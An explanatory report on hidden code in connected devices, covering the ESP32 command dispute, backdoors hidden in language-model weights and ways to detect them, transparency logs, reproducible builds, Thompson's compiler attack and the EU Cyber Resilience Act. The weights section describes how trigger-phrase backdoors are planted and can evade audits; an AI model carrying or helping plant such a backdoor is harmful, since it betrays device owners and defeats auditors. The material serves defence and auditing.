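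The 29 undocumented commands in Espressif's ESP32 chip caused a similar misunderstanding. Tarlogic announced them as a backdoor on 6 March 2025. Three days later it changed this description to a "hidden feature", but maintained that the commands could help someone conceal a backdoor in the chip. Espressif (2025) replied the next day that they were debugging commands that nobody could trigger by Bluetooth or over the internet, and complained that some news reports still called them a "backdoor".

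Jain gives Espressif's technical argument in *ESP32 Undocumented Bluetooth Commands*. The commands pass between two layers of Bluetooth software, and in most ESP32 products both layers run on the same chip as part of one program. Anyone who can send the commands in those products is already running code with full control of the chip, so they gain nothing from the commands.

Jain describes one exception, in which the ESP32 serves only as a radio for a separate main processor. An intruder who has taken over the main processor could use the commands to affect the radio chip. This arrangement is less common, but a check of the main system may miss code hidden in the radio chip's memory.

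The original ESP32 has these commands, but Espressif's newer series do not. Hackaday's *The ESP32 Bluetooth Backdoor That Wasn't* (2025) reports that security researcher Xeno Kovah objected to calling them a backdoor because Bluetooth chips from Texas Instruments, Broadcom and others have similar commands. If the ESP32's commands were a backdoor, millions of other chips would have one too. *Tarlogic discovers undocumented HCI commands in Espressif's ESP32 module* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, says the commands are not a security risk by themselves but reflect bad practice.

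Espressif released a fix in May 2025 and promised to document all such commands. The fix protects an existing product only if the brand that sold it releases a firmware update and the owner installs it.

### Weights that an auditor can hash but not read

An analyst can follow the steps in a decompiled program, but an AI model's weights contain no such steps, and no single weight encodes "obey this phrase". A television that openly includes a language model for its voice assistant could therefore have a backdoor hidden in the model's weights. The assistant might behave normally for years and then follow forbidden instructions when someone says a certain sentence.

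An auditor can hash the weights file. If the hash matches that of a model published by a well-known developer, the television's maker has not altered the weights, and other researchers may already have examined them. But if the maker has retrained or quantised the model, the hash will be new and won't show what changed.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors of this kind are impossible to detect in practice. They studied classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. If approval is 1 and refusal is −1, the company wants to be able to turn any application *x* into a very similar application *x*′ for which the classifier *h* gives the opposite answer:

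*h*(*x*′) = −*h*(*x*)

One of their methods uses digital signatures and works on any classifier. The company adds a hidden check that flips the answer if minor details of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, contain a valid signature. Only the company has the private key, so the bank could test applications for years without finding one that triggers the backdoor. Even if it saw a triggering application, it could not make another. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures. It covers only a bank that submits applications and sees the answers, because someone who examined the model itself might notice the added check.

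Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for two simple types of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer. Training for both starts from random numbers. The company replaces these with numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern, then trains the model normally on the bank's data. Even if the bank receives the weights, the training data and the starting numbers, no efficient test can distinguish this model from a clean one. The proofs depend on the widely held assumption that certain mathematical problems can't be solved in a reasonable time. For random Fourier features, these are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and for the neural network, the problem is finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

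These proofs rule out a detector that works on every model. The stronger proof covers only designs much simpler than modern language models, which have many layers, so a backdoor in a language model might still be detectable.

The remedies are also limited. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a mathematical proof that the company followed the agreed training procedure, but such proofs take far more computing than the training alone. Adding random noise to each application can disrupt a backdoor if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. A little extra training does not remove signature-based backdoors.

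*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more encouraging result about attackers who can only poison the training data, by adding examples with the response they want. This kind of backdoor works only if the training process learns from those examples which inputs are triggers. An auditor with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the process and get a model that recognises the triggers too. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to install a trigger that is too complicated for the auditor to learn. If the backdoor misses a share *ε*₁ of triggers and reacts by mistake to a share *ε*₀ of other inputs, the auditor's model makes errors on at most the larger of those two shares.

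Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the auditor both succeeded when the secret trigger was simple, but did no better than chance when it was designed to be mathematically hard to learn.

This would help if an outsider had slipped bad examples into a television maker's training data, but much less against the maker itself, which can edit the weights directly or choose the random numbers, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs. The auditor also needs examples of the trigger, which someone who has just bought a television is unlikely to have.

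Researchers have built detectors that don't need such examples. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for models whose weights are public. Poisoned models tend to memorise some of their poisoned examples, and the scanner tries to make them repeat those examples. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* notes that the scanner offers no formal guarantee and can't repair a poisoned model, so the user's main option is to discard the model.

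Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*). Their own method compares the suspect model with a clean public one. They train the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's. Because those prompts don't include the trigger, the clean model never learns the hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for those that produce the largest differences in activity between the two.

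In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. On prompts that triggered the quotes, the difference between the models was 204 standard deviations above its average for ordinary prompts, compared with about 4 on prompts that came close to the trigger. The method then ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they looked. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, it scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor that responded only to a fixed code word, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

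These are good results for a method that doesn't need to know the trigger, but the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter but less so for a random string that only the attacker knows.

*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, shows what an auditor can learn once the trigger is known. The researchers trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters to switch from English to French or German after certain fixed sequences. They could then identify prompts containing a trigger almost perfectly from the models' internal activity. However, the internal features that revealed a trigger did not always control the response, so switching them off may leave the backdoor working.

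All these detectors need access to the model's weights or internal activity, and a television maker may encrypt the weights file. An auditor who can't confirm that the model is safe can still examine the ordinary code around it to see what the model is able to do. Even a backdoored model can do little harm if that code lets the voice assistant choose only from a fixed list of commands such as "volume up" and "next channel". The auditor has much more reason to worry about a hidden backdoor if the assistant can install software or contact any server.

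## Pixel Binary Transparency and reproducible builds: checking the firm that signs

An audit of a television's firmware protects other owners only if their sets run the same firmware. The maker could sign a second version for one household, and that household's television would accept it too. A transparency log makes such a version harder to keep secret. It is a public, append-only list of released files, and outsiders can detect whether anyone later changes or removes an entry.

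Auditors would much rather read source code than the compiled code that devices run. With reproducible builds, anyone can compile the published source and get exactly the file that the maker released, so auditors know they are reading the right source.

### Google's log of Pixel firmware

Google runs a transparency log for its Pixel phones. According to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency*, the company adds an entry whenever it releases a factory image for the Pixel 6 or a newer phone. Each entry consists of the build fingerprint (a readable string that identifies the Android version) and a hash of all the data that Android Verified Boot uses to check the image. The log doesn't contain the firmware itself, which Google publishes on a separate download page.

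The log arranges its hashes in a tree, much like the one that protects a phone's system partition, but with only two hashes under each parent:

parent = H(left ‖ right)

Google publishes the root hash at the top in a small signed file called a checkpoint.

Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* gives the commands for checking a phone. The owner connects it to a computer and reads out its build fingerprint and verified boot hash. Google's verification tool then does the following:

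1. It hashes the two items together, which gives the hash of the log entry they should match.
2. It fetches the neighbouring hash from the log and combines the two to get their parent.
3. It repeats this with each parent's neighbour until it reaches the top of the tree.
4. It compares the result with the root hash in the checkpoint, and prints "OK" if they match or "FAILURE" if they don't.

The hashes that the tool fetches make up an inclusion proof. Each step up the tree halves the number of hashes in a layer, so the proof for a log with *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes. For 1,000 entries, that is 10 hashes. Google uses 32-byte SHA-256 hashes, so the proof is 320 bytes. A log with a million entries would need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

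Few owners will do this, because they would first have to install a programming language and Android's debugging tool. The commands also rely on the phone to report its own hash, and an altered phone could report the hash of a genuine image, though a signed attestation report is harder to fake. An owner can also download a factory image, calculate its hash on a computer, check that hash against the log, and install the image.

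### How outsiders detect a rewritten log

An inclusion proof is of little use if Google can quietly change old entries. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023) therefore also describes a consistency proof, which shows that entries have only been added to the log, not changed or removed.

Suppose the log had four entries yesterday and has eight today. The left half of today's tree should be yesterday's tree, so

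today's root = H(yesterday's root ‖ hash of entries 5 to 8)

Someone who saved yesterday's root needs only one more hash to check that the earlier entries haven't changed. If Google had changed entry 2 overnight, the left half would have a different hash, and combining the saved root with the additional hash would not produce today's root.

Witnesses are people or organisations that save the roots and repeat this check. Google says third parties do this continually, so owners don't have to, and it has published witness software for anyone who wants to join them.

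A dishonest operator could try to get around the witnesses by keeping two logs, one for the public and one for a single victim. The victim's log would have an extra entry for a special image. Each log would grow correctly, and the victim's tool would print "OK" because it gets the checkpoint from the operator's own server. To detect this, the victim has to compare that checkpoint with one from a witness. If the two checkpoints cover the same number of entries but have different roots, the operator has signed two conflicting versions of the log, which has no easy innocent explanation.

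### What an entry proves

A successful check proves that Google has listed this exact image in its public log as an official one. This helps if someone steals Google's signing key and signs an altered image. A phone would accept the signature, but the image would be missing from the log. Google adds log entries in a separate process from signing, so the thief would have to break into that process too. Owners of the PCs affected by PKfail had no such log to check.

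The log also makes it risky for Google itself to prepare a special image for one person, for instance under government pressure. If Google left the image out of the log, the victim's check would fail. If Google listed it, anyone who compared the log with the download page could see an entry with no matching download.

None of this shows that an image is harmless. Google says it audits its code before adding an entry, so that owners "can transitively trust" that a listed image has passed. This gives owners a reason to trust Google's auditors, but the entry contains no audit results for outsiders to examine. If Google put an unwanted language model in its next image, it would list the image as usual and every check would succeed.

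The same image can also behave differently on different phones. Keenadu stayed inactive on tablets with Chinese settings, and a more selective program could activate only on the phone with a particular serial number. But the attacker would have to include the program in every copy of the image, where any researcher might find it.

### From system images to apps

For years Google's log covered only factory images, although Android phones also receive many updates through the app store. In 2026 Google extended the scheme to its own Android apps, including Google Play Services, and to Mainline modules, parts of the operating system it updates separately. Google's *Android Mainline Modules Transparency* commits the company to listing every module it offers as an update through Google Play.

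Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a log entry a "certificate of intent", meaning that Google intended to release the file, whereas a signature shows only where the file came from. A signed test version that leaked from Google's offices would have a valid signature but no log entry. Google promises entries for apps released after 1 May 2026. Apps last updated before then don't appear in the log, as Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks* points out, so a missing entry for an old app is not a sign of tampering.

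Google also writes that nobody, itself included, can modify this software without creating a public record. This is slightly overstated, because Google could still send one person an unlisted version and would be caught only if someone checked that person's phone. The two categories it lists also leave out data that an app downloads later, such as the weights of a language model.

The newer logs cover Google's apps on other brands' devices, but not those brands' system images. The owner of an infected Alldocube tablet could have confirmed that Google Play Services was genuine while Keenadu ran in the system underneath.

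Google encourages other manufacturers to run their own logs. Apple has had one since 2024 for the servers that handle some of its AI features, and the Go programming language has had one for software packages since 2019. No maker of televisions or household appliances seems to run one.

### Compiling the source a second time

Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the method of the same name, notes that anyone can inspect free software's source code, but almost everybody installs a file that someone else compiled. Someone who breaks into the compiling machine can add a backdoor without touching the source. If several independent groups compile the same source and all get the released file, an intruder could have added a backdoor this way only by breaking into every group's machine.

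Ordinary software often fails this test for innocent reasons. A compiler may write the date into its output, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Developers have to remove every such difference before the hashes will match.

Reproducible Builds used to test this on OpenWrt, an open-source operating system that people install on routers, by compiling everything twice under different conditions. For the second build, the computer's clock ran 398 days ahead, its language was Estonian instead of English, and its file system shuffled the order of files. Reproducible Builds' *OpenWrt* (2024) gives results for ath79, a large family of router chips, and the group also published results for two smaller families, sunxi and omap.

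| Chip family | Date of test | Identical firmware images | Identical software packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ath79/generic | 28 October 2024 | 930 of 969 (95.9%) | 1,748 of 1,748 |
| omap/generic | 8 November 2024 | 1 of 9 (11.1%) | 1,617 of 1,617 |
| sunxi/cortexa8 | 9 November 2024 | 0 of 12 | 1,621 of 1,621 |

The packages matched every time, so the differences probably arose when the build tools assembled the packages and the kernel into an image. One careless step at that stage can make every image for a chip family fail to reproduce. Results vary so much between chip families that the 95.9% for ath79 is weak evidence about OpenWrt as a whole.

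These tests looked for accidental differences and would have missed most tampering. Reproducible Builds' *OpenWrt* explains that both builds ran on the same system with the same compiler. An intruder on that system could have added the same backdoor to both. A better test is to compile the source elsewhere and compare the result with the file that users download. Reproducible Builds marked the old tests as disabled in August 2025 (Levsen, 2025, *mark trbo/openwrt as disabled*). In July 2026 it announced a new page that shows rebuilds of OpenWrt's packages and firmware images.

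OpenWrt's builds have become more reproducible since 2024, though nobody seems to have published a newer success rate. In July 2026 the developer Paul Spooren found that OpenWrt's build system was signing images with a fake key. The project had never signed its firmware properly, so the signature served no purpose, and it stopped rebuilt images from matching. He added a setting to turn it off and reported in *Disabling fake signing of firmware images* (Spooren, 2026) that images for one chip family, armsr/armv8, were now fully reproducible. In the release notes for OpenWrt 25.12.5 that month, the project said only that builds were "now more reproducible".

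Gingerich (2026) went further in *OpenWrt is reproducible! How we got there and what we learned*, his summary of a talk for a conference that October. He described the whole system as fully reproducible "for a few months now". The developers may well have fixed the remaining chip families by then, but he gives no figures.

An outsider can't recreate the firm's signature without its private key, so they have to remove the signature from the released file and compare the rest with their own build.

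### Mismatches that are not tampering

A rebuild that doesn't match the published software is weak evidence of a backdoor. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues, whose work Reproducible Builds summarises, studied 12,180 popular releases of Python software. Depending on the rebuilding tool, 15.4% or 19.1% of the rebuilt packages were identical to the published ones. They then wrote a program that ignores differences that don't affect what the software does, and it accepted 60.2% and 78.9% as equivalent. An auditor who treated every mismatch as an attack would have raised thousands of false alarms.

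Rebuilding also gets harder with time. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps from F-Droid, a store for open-source apps that had already confirmed them all as reproducible. They compiled 83%, and 94% of those were still identical to the originals, or about 78% overall. Most failures came from missing components that the apps needed. A television can last ten years, so someone should rebuild its firmware when the maker releases it, while those components are still available.

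The rebuilder must also start from the source that reviewers have read. Li, Jiang and colleagues compared 2,984 popular Python packages with the public history of their code, and found that version labels did not reliably identify the matching source for 15% of them. An attacker can exploit this by adding code to the source archive that the build machine downloads but not to the public history.

### Thompson's compiler

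A program can contain a backdoor even if independent groups all rebuild it from clean source and get identical files. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Thompson first changed a compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a second password that he knew. The change was visible in the compiler's source code but not in the login program's.

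A compiler is a program that someone has to compile, usually with an earlier version of itself. So Thompson made his compiler recognise its own source too, and add both tricks whenever it compiled that source. He compiled this version once and then deleted the tricks from the source. The clean source still produced a bad compiler, because the existing bad compiler put the tricks back each time.

If every group that rebuilds a router's firmware uses a copy of that compiler, they will all get the same backdoor and report a match. A cruder version of this attack reached users in 2015, when developers in China downloaded altered copies of Apple's programming tools. These copies added malware, known as XcodeGhost, to the apps built with them. They didn't insert the malware into new copies of themselves, and anyone who had rebuilt the apps with Apple's genuine tools would have seen a difference.

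### Wheeler's second compiler

In 2005, the software security researcher David A. Wheeler published an answer called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second, independent compiler to check the suspect one. He gave a formal proof of it in his 2009 doctoral dissertation.

Let *A* be the suspect compiler, *S* its source code, and *T* the independent compiler. The check has two steps:

*B* = the result of compiling *S* with *T*

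*C* = the result of compiling *S* with *B*

*B* won't be identical to *A*, because *T* translates source code into different instructions. But *B* and an untampered *A* should both behave as *S* specifies, so compiling *S* with either one should produce the same file, *C*. If *A* was made by compiling *S* with an earlier copy of itself, *C* should match *A* bit for bit. A compiler with Thompson's tricks would contain extra code that *C* lacks.

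Wheeler tried this on several compilers, including GCC, a large compiler that many Linux systems rely on. He also tried it on a small compiler containing an attack like Thompson's, and the comparison exposed the attack.

The method needs the exact source of the suspect compiler and a second compiler, *T*, that can compile it. *T* can have bugs and even backdoors, as long as no backdoor affects this compilation. Compiling must also give the same result each time, and the tester has to know which settings and which earlier compiler produced *A*. The computer that runs the test and compares the files must also be trustworthy, because a compromised one could report a false match.

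These conditions are reasonable for a popular open-source compiler but much harder to meet for an appliance whose chip maker supplies its own closed compiler, since outsiders have no source to compile. Even a perfect result shows only that the compiler matches its source, so somebody still has to read the source code of both the compiler and the firmware.

### The same measures applied to Keenadu

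Keenadu got into tablets through malicious code in the firmware's source tree, the collection of files that the build tools turn into an image. The tools included that code by working normally, so the attack didn't require a compromised compiler.

A public log would not have revealed the infection, because the infected images were official releases and Alldocube would have listed them. Kaspersky could show when one model became infected only because Alldocube had left its old files online, and the company could have deleted them or replaced them with clean ones. With a log, anyone who had saved an infected file could still have proved that it was an official release, as long as its hash was listed. If nobody had kept the file, the hash alone would not have helped.

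Rebuilding the firmware from the same files would not have revealed Keenadu. Those files included the malicious library, already compiled, so the rebuild would have produced the same infected image.

Comparing the source with Google's public Android code would have worked better, because it would have shown the call that the attacker added to the logging function. According to Securelist, the call was to a function named "__log_check_tag_count". That name looks natural in a logging program, so a hurried reviewer might have accepted it. A reviewer who looked for the function's source would have found only the compiled library.

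**A rule against unexplained compiled files** would have flagged that library. It requires every compiled file in the source tree to have either its own source or a named supplier who confirms its hash, and MediaTek could not have confirmed this fake component. The library also still contained the locations of its source files on the developer's Windows computer, in a folder called "ak-client", which a simple search for readable text would have found. But the rule works only if somebody asks the supplier. A chip maker's folder can hold a great many legitimate compiled files, and a brand that approved them all together would have approved Keenadu too.

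Attackers can also disguise compiled code as files that need no source. In 2024 developers discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program found on many Linux systems. The compiled part of the backdoor was hidden in files that looked like damaged test data. A strict rule would have to cover test files, pictures and any other file that people can't read as text.

An AI model's weights fall into the same category. The build tools copy them into the image, so a repeated build would reproduce a hidden model just as it reproduced Keenadu's library. Repeating the training would be expensive and might not give identical weights. In practice, the maker would have to list the weights file and its hash, and explain where the file came from and why the product needs it. A thin client in readable source would be easier for a reviewer to find, but it could also arrive as a compiled library from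 a supplier.

### Why few appliance makers do any of this

A brand often can't publish all of its source code, because it never receives the source of some components and chip makers' licences may forbid it from sharing what it does receive. An outsider can still rebuild the open parts of a router's firmware and compare them with the release, which narrows down where a backdoor could be.

The work is also expensive for a product with a thin margin. Gingerich calls OpenWrt's result the culmination of many years of work, even though the project's developers already shared their code. A kettle maker would have to coordinate several suppliers and keep old versions of their tools, and most buyers would never know it had done so. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in May that Debian, a widely used version of Linux, would ship reproducible packages from its next release, so at least some of the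 open-source software that appliance makers reuse should become easier to check.

Makers also worry about trade secrets, since published source code could help a competitor copy features such as a television's picture processing. This is a fair objection to publishing source code, but a weak one to a log, which needs only a version name and a hash. A log can still embarrass a company, since anyone could see when it stopped issuing updates or that it had released an image it never announced.

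A log is by far the cheapest of these measures, and a maker could start one without its suppliers' permission. If the maker also kept every listed image available for download, researchers could examine a television's firmware as Kaspersky examined the firmware of Alldocube's tablets. Customers have given makers little reason to do even this, but regulation may change that. Gingerich expects reproducible firmware to help with new requirements for routers.

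## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: what makers must check and disclose

Makers of connected devices have had little commercial reason to look hard for hidden code in their own firmware, but the EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will soon give them a legal reason. It covers almost any hardware or software that can connect to another device or a network. National authorities can fine a company that breaks the Act's main requirements up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

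The Act also covers cloud services that a maker designs and that a product needs for one of its functions. DJI's message server is one such service, so a fault like the one in the Romo would count as a fault in the vacuum. The Act doesn't cover an AI service that an unrelated company runs, but it does cover a thin client that contacts the service from a kettle, because the client is part of the kettle's firmware.

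### Which duties apply already

Makers have had to report attacks on their products since 11 September 2026. Nearly all the other rules, including those on protecting firmware, apply from 11 December 2027. A television that first went on the EU market before that date is exempt from the later rules unless someone substantially modifies it, but its maker must still report attacks. The rules apply to each unit, so new sets that a maker supplies in 2028 must comply even if the model launched in 2026.

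The changes made or proposed in 2026 do not move these dates. An amendment to the EU's AI rules took effect on 2 August and added a provision on complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, according to Digital Policy Alert. The European Commission also drafted a two-month delay, but only for the technical standards that support the Act, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). In December 2026, Stanislavova's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) still gave 11 December 2027 as the main starting date.

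### What the Act requires of firmware

The Act requires a product to protect its programs "against any manipulation or modification not authorised by the user" and to "report on corruptions". Secure boot is an obvious way to meet the first half of this requirement, but the Act doesn't name it or say who should receive the reports. The requirement applies only where the maker finds it relevant in its own risk assessment. A maker that decides it isn't relevant must explain why in the product's technical file, which authorities can demand but buyers have no right to see.

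The words "by the user" are odd, because secure boot checks whether the maker, not the user, approved the code. Read literally, the rule would forbid a maker from adding a language model to a television without the owner's agreement. But under the Act, many products should also install security updates automatically by default, so a maker could argue that owners agree to updates in general.

Makers must provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Where technically feasible, they must keep these separate from updates that add features. An owner could then refuse a new language model and still get security fixes. This would help in cases like Chrome's, where the model arrived within minutes of a list of revoked certificates. However, the opt-out that the Act guarantees is for automatic security updates, so it doesn't help someone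 who objects only to new features.

A feature update can also count as a "substantial modification", and the maker must then assess the product again. Roughly, an update qualifies if it changes what the product is for, or raises its security risk, in a way the maker hadn't foreseen. Adding a language model that could operate the television would probably qualify, unless the maker had planned for it from the start.

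Makers must keep each security update available for at least ten years, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer. That should make it easier to work out when an infection began, as Kaspersky did with Alldocube's old files. But the Act doesn't require makers to list these updates in a transparency log.

### The list of components

Makers must also draw up a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product's software. It must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", meaning the components the product uses directly, but not necessarily the parts inside them. Authorities can request the list, and makers decide whether to share it with buyers.

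Such a list might reveal little. In the Keenadu case, a tablet brand could have truthfully listed a package of MediaTek components without mentioning the fake library inside it.

It is also unclear whether an AI model belongs on the list. The Act defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code", and a file of weights contains only numbers. The runtime that loads the weights is code, so a careful reader might still notice that a television contained a program for running language models.

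### Reporting within 24 hours

A maker must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A vulnerability counts as "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the system owner's permission. Severe incidents include any that have put malicious code into a product or could do so.

Suppose a router maker learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that criminals are using a flaw in its firmware. It must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available or, for a severe incident, within a month of the fuller notification. The maker must also tell affected users, and the authorities may tell them if it doesn't.

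Makers report incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities through a single website, which passes each report to national cybersecurity response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA, *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Before this, companies mostly disclosed flaws voluntarily (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026).

The reporting deadline runs from when the maker becomes aware of the problem, so a maker that never looks for problems has nothing to report. From December 2027 makers must also carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews", which should make it harder to plead ignorance. Researchers and other outsiders can report problems voluntarily, and the response team must then inform the maker if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

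There is little experience with the reporting duty so far. The reporting website opened on the day the duty began, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). Nobody seems to have published how many reports makers have filed, or whether any concerned hidden code. ENISA's first report on trends isn't due until September 2028.

### A kettle, a router and a smart lock

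Most makers may assess their own products and attach the CE mark, the label that declares a product meets EU rules. The Act is stricter with products whose failure could do more damage:

| Product | Category | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle, light bulb, television | Ordinary | The maker |
| Router, smart lock, home security camera | Important, class I | The maker, if it fully applies a recognised standard or has a suitable EU certificate; otherwise an outside assessor |
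| Firewall, tamper-resistant microcontroller | Important, class II | An outside assessor, or an EU certification scheme |
| Smart card, smart meter gateway | Critical | An EU certification scheme where the EU requires one; otherwise as for class II |

A product's core function determines its class, so a television stays in the first row even though it contains an operating system, which is a class I product when sold separately. This can produce strange results. For example, a microcontroller with security features is in class I, but a kettle that contains one is not.

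Router and lock makers can't yet be sure whether they can assess their own products or will need an outside assessor. A general standard came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, and more specific ones are to follow. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) lists drafts for routers, smart home security systems and boot managers, which control how a device starts. Poireault expected final versions by December. A standard allows self-assessment only once the EU has listed it in its Official Journal, so a late router standard would send many makers to outside assessors. EU countries are required only to "strive" to have enough of these assessors by 11 December 2026.

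In the usual procedure, an outside assessor examines the maker's documents and tests samples of one or more critical parts, but doesn't necessarily read the firmware. This should catch a missing signature check, though it could easily miss a backdoor that waits two and a half months before doing anything.

### "Should" in the European standard, "must" in the UK

ETSI EN 303 645, an older standard for consumer device security from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is more specific than the Act about altered firmware but requires less. Under the standard, a device "should verify its software using secure boot mechanisms". If it detects an unauthorised change, it "should alert the user and/or administrator" and should connect only to the networks it needs to send the alert.

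ETSI's standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. EN 303 645 only recommends secure boot and warnings about unauthorized software changes, so a maker can claim to meet the standard with a device that has neither. For updates that arrive over a network, the device "shall verify the authenticity and integrity of each update". A bulb could meet that requirement and still start firmware that a reseller had written directly to its flash memory.

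The UK made a small part of this standard binding in April 2024. Passwords must be unique to each product or chosen by the user. Makers must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and state how long, at minimum, they will provide security updates. A television with a hidden language model could comply with all of these rules. They don't require secure boot or a warning about altered firmware, and they set no minimum length for the update period.

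### Judging by origin or by evidence

The United States has a voluntary label for secure products and a growing set of restrictions on where equipment can come from. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment for sale, created the label, the Cyber Trust Mark, in 2024. UL Solutions, which rated DJI's vacuum, was supposed to run the labeling program but withdrew in December 2025.

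The FCC's restrictions have more force. The agency keeps a list of equipment that US authorities consider a national security risk, and it won't approve new models of anything on it. At first the list covered equipment from particular companies, such as Huawei and ZTE. In March 2026 the FCC added all consumer routers produced abroad, whatever the brand, except those that US security departments clear. Models already approved could stay on sale.

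The best argument for judging devices by origin is that nobody can test an update that doesn't exist yet. Alldocube's NFE tablet was clean at launch but infected by its next version. A government that can order a company to sign malicious firmware could use an update to compromise a router that has passed every test. Testing is also unreliable when the maker is dishonest, as Videostrong's certified television boxes showed, whereas a rule about origin doesn't require finding the backdoor first.

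But a device's country of origin is weak evidence of whether it is harmful. The microphone in the Chinese NanoKVM had an innocent explanation, while the leaked PKfail test key came from an American firmware supplier. A ban on foreign routers would not stop an intruder from breaking into a domestic one, and it would give foreign makers no incentive to publish their source code or a log of their firmware. Origin seems reasonable to consider when deciding whom to trust with future updates, especially for equipment in power stations or government offices, but for a household router it is a poor substitute for examining the firmware.

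Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, authorities judging how serious a product's risk is "shall also consider non-technical risk factors", which include a foreign government's undue influence over a supplier. Member countries may also restrict products on such grounds.

### Two televisions with hidden code

Suppose an intruder breaks into a family's television over the internet in 2028 and installs a thin client in its firmware. The intruder has committed a crime, but the Act regulates companies that make or sell products. The maker is in breach if it shipped the television with a flaw it knew attackers could use, or with protection too weak for the risk. If the intruder used a flaw that nobody knew about, the maker may not yet have breached the Act. Once the maker learns of the attack, it has 24 hours to report it.

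The family could find out from the television itself, which is supposed to report corruption. Otherwise they would depend on someone noticing strange traffic. A reseller that installed the thin client before selling the set would probably count as the manufacturer under the Act, because it had substantially modified the product. It would then have the original maker's duties and would be in breach of several.

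On a second television, a supplier hides a language model in a driver package, and the brand signs the finished firmware. The firmware passes secure boot, and the set has no corruption to report. The duty most clearly at issue is the "due diligence" that makers must exercise so that other firms' components don't compromise the product. A brand that never asked what was in the package would struggle to show due diligence, while one that had checked carefully and been deceived would have a better defence. The Act might not apply to the supplier at all if it sold the package only to a brand outside the EU.

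An outside researcher would probably find the model first, as happened with Keenadu. If the model gave the supplier access to people's televisions, the brand would have to report it, tell owners, and either fix the sets, withdraw them from sale or recall them. The EU importer would have to act too, which matters when a distant brand ignores European authorities. If buyers order directly from an overseas website, there may be no importer to pursue.

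A brand that added the model itself is unlikely to report it. Authorities can demand the brand's internal documents and buy sets under a false name, so the brand can't send them specially cleaned ones. They would still have to run a set long enough to catch code that arrives late, as Videostrong's and Keenadu's did.
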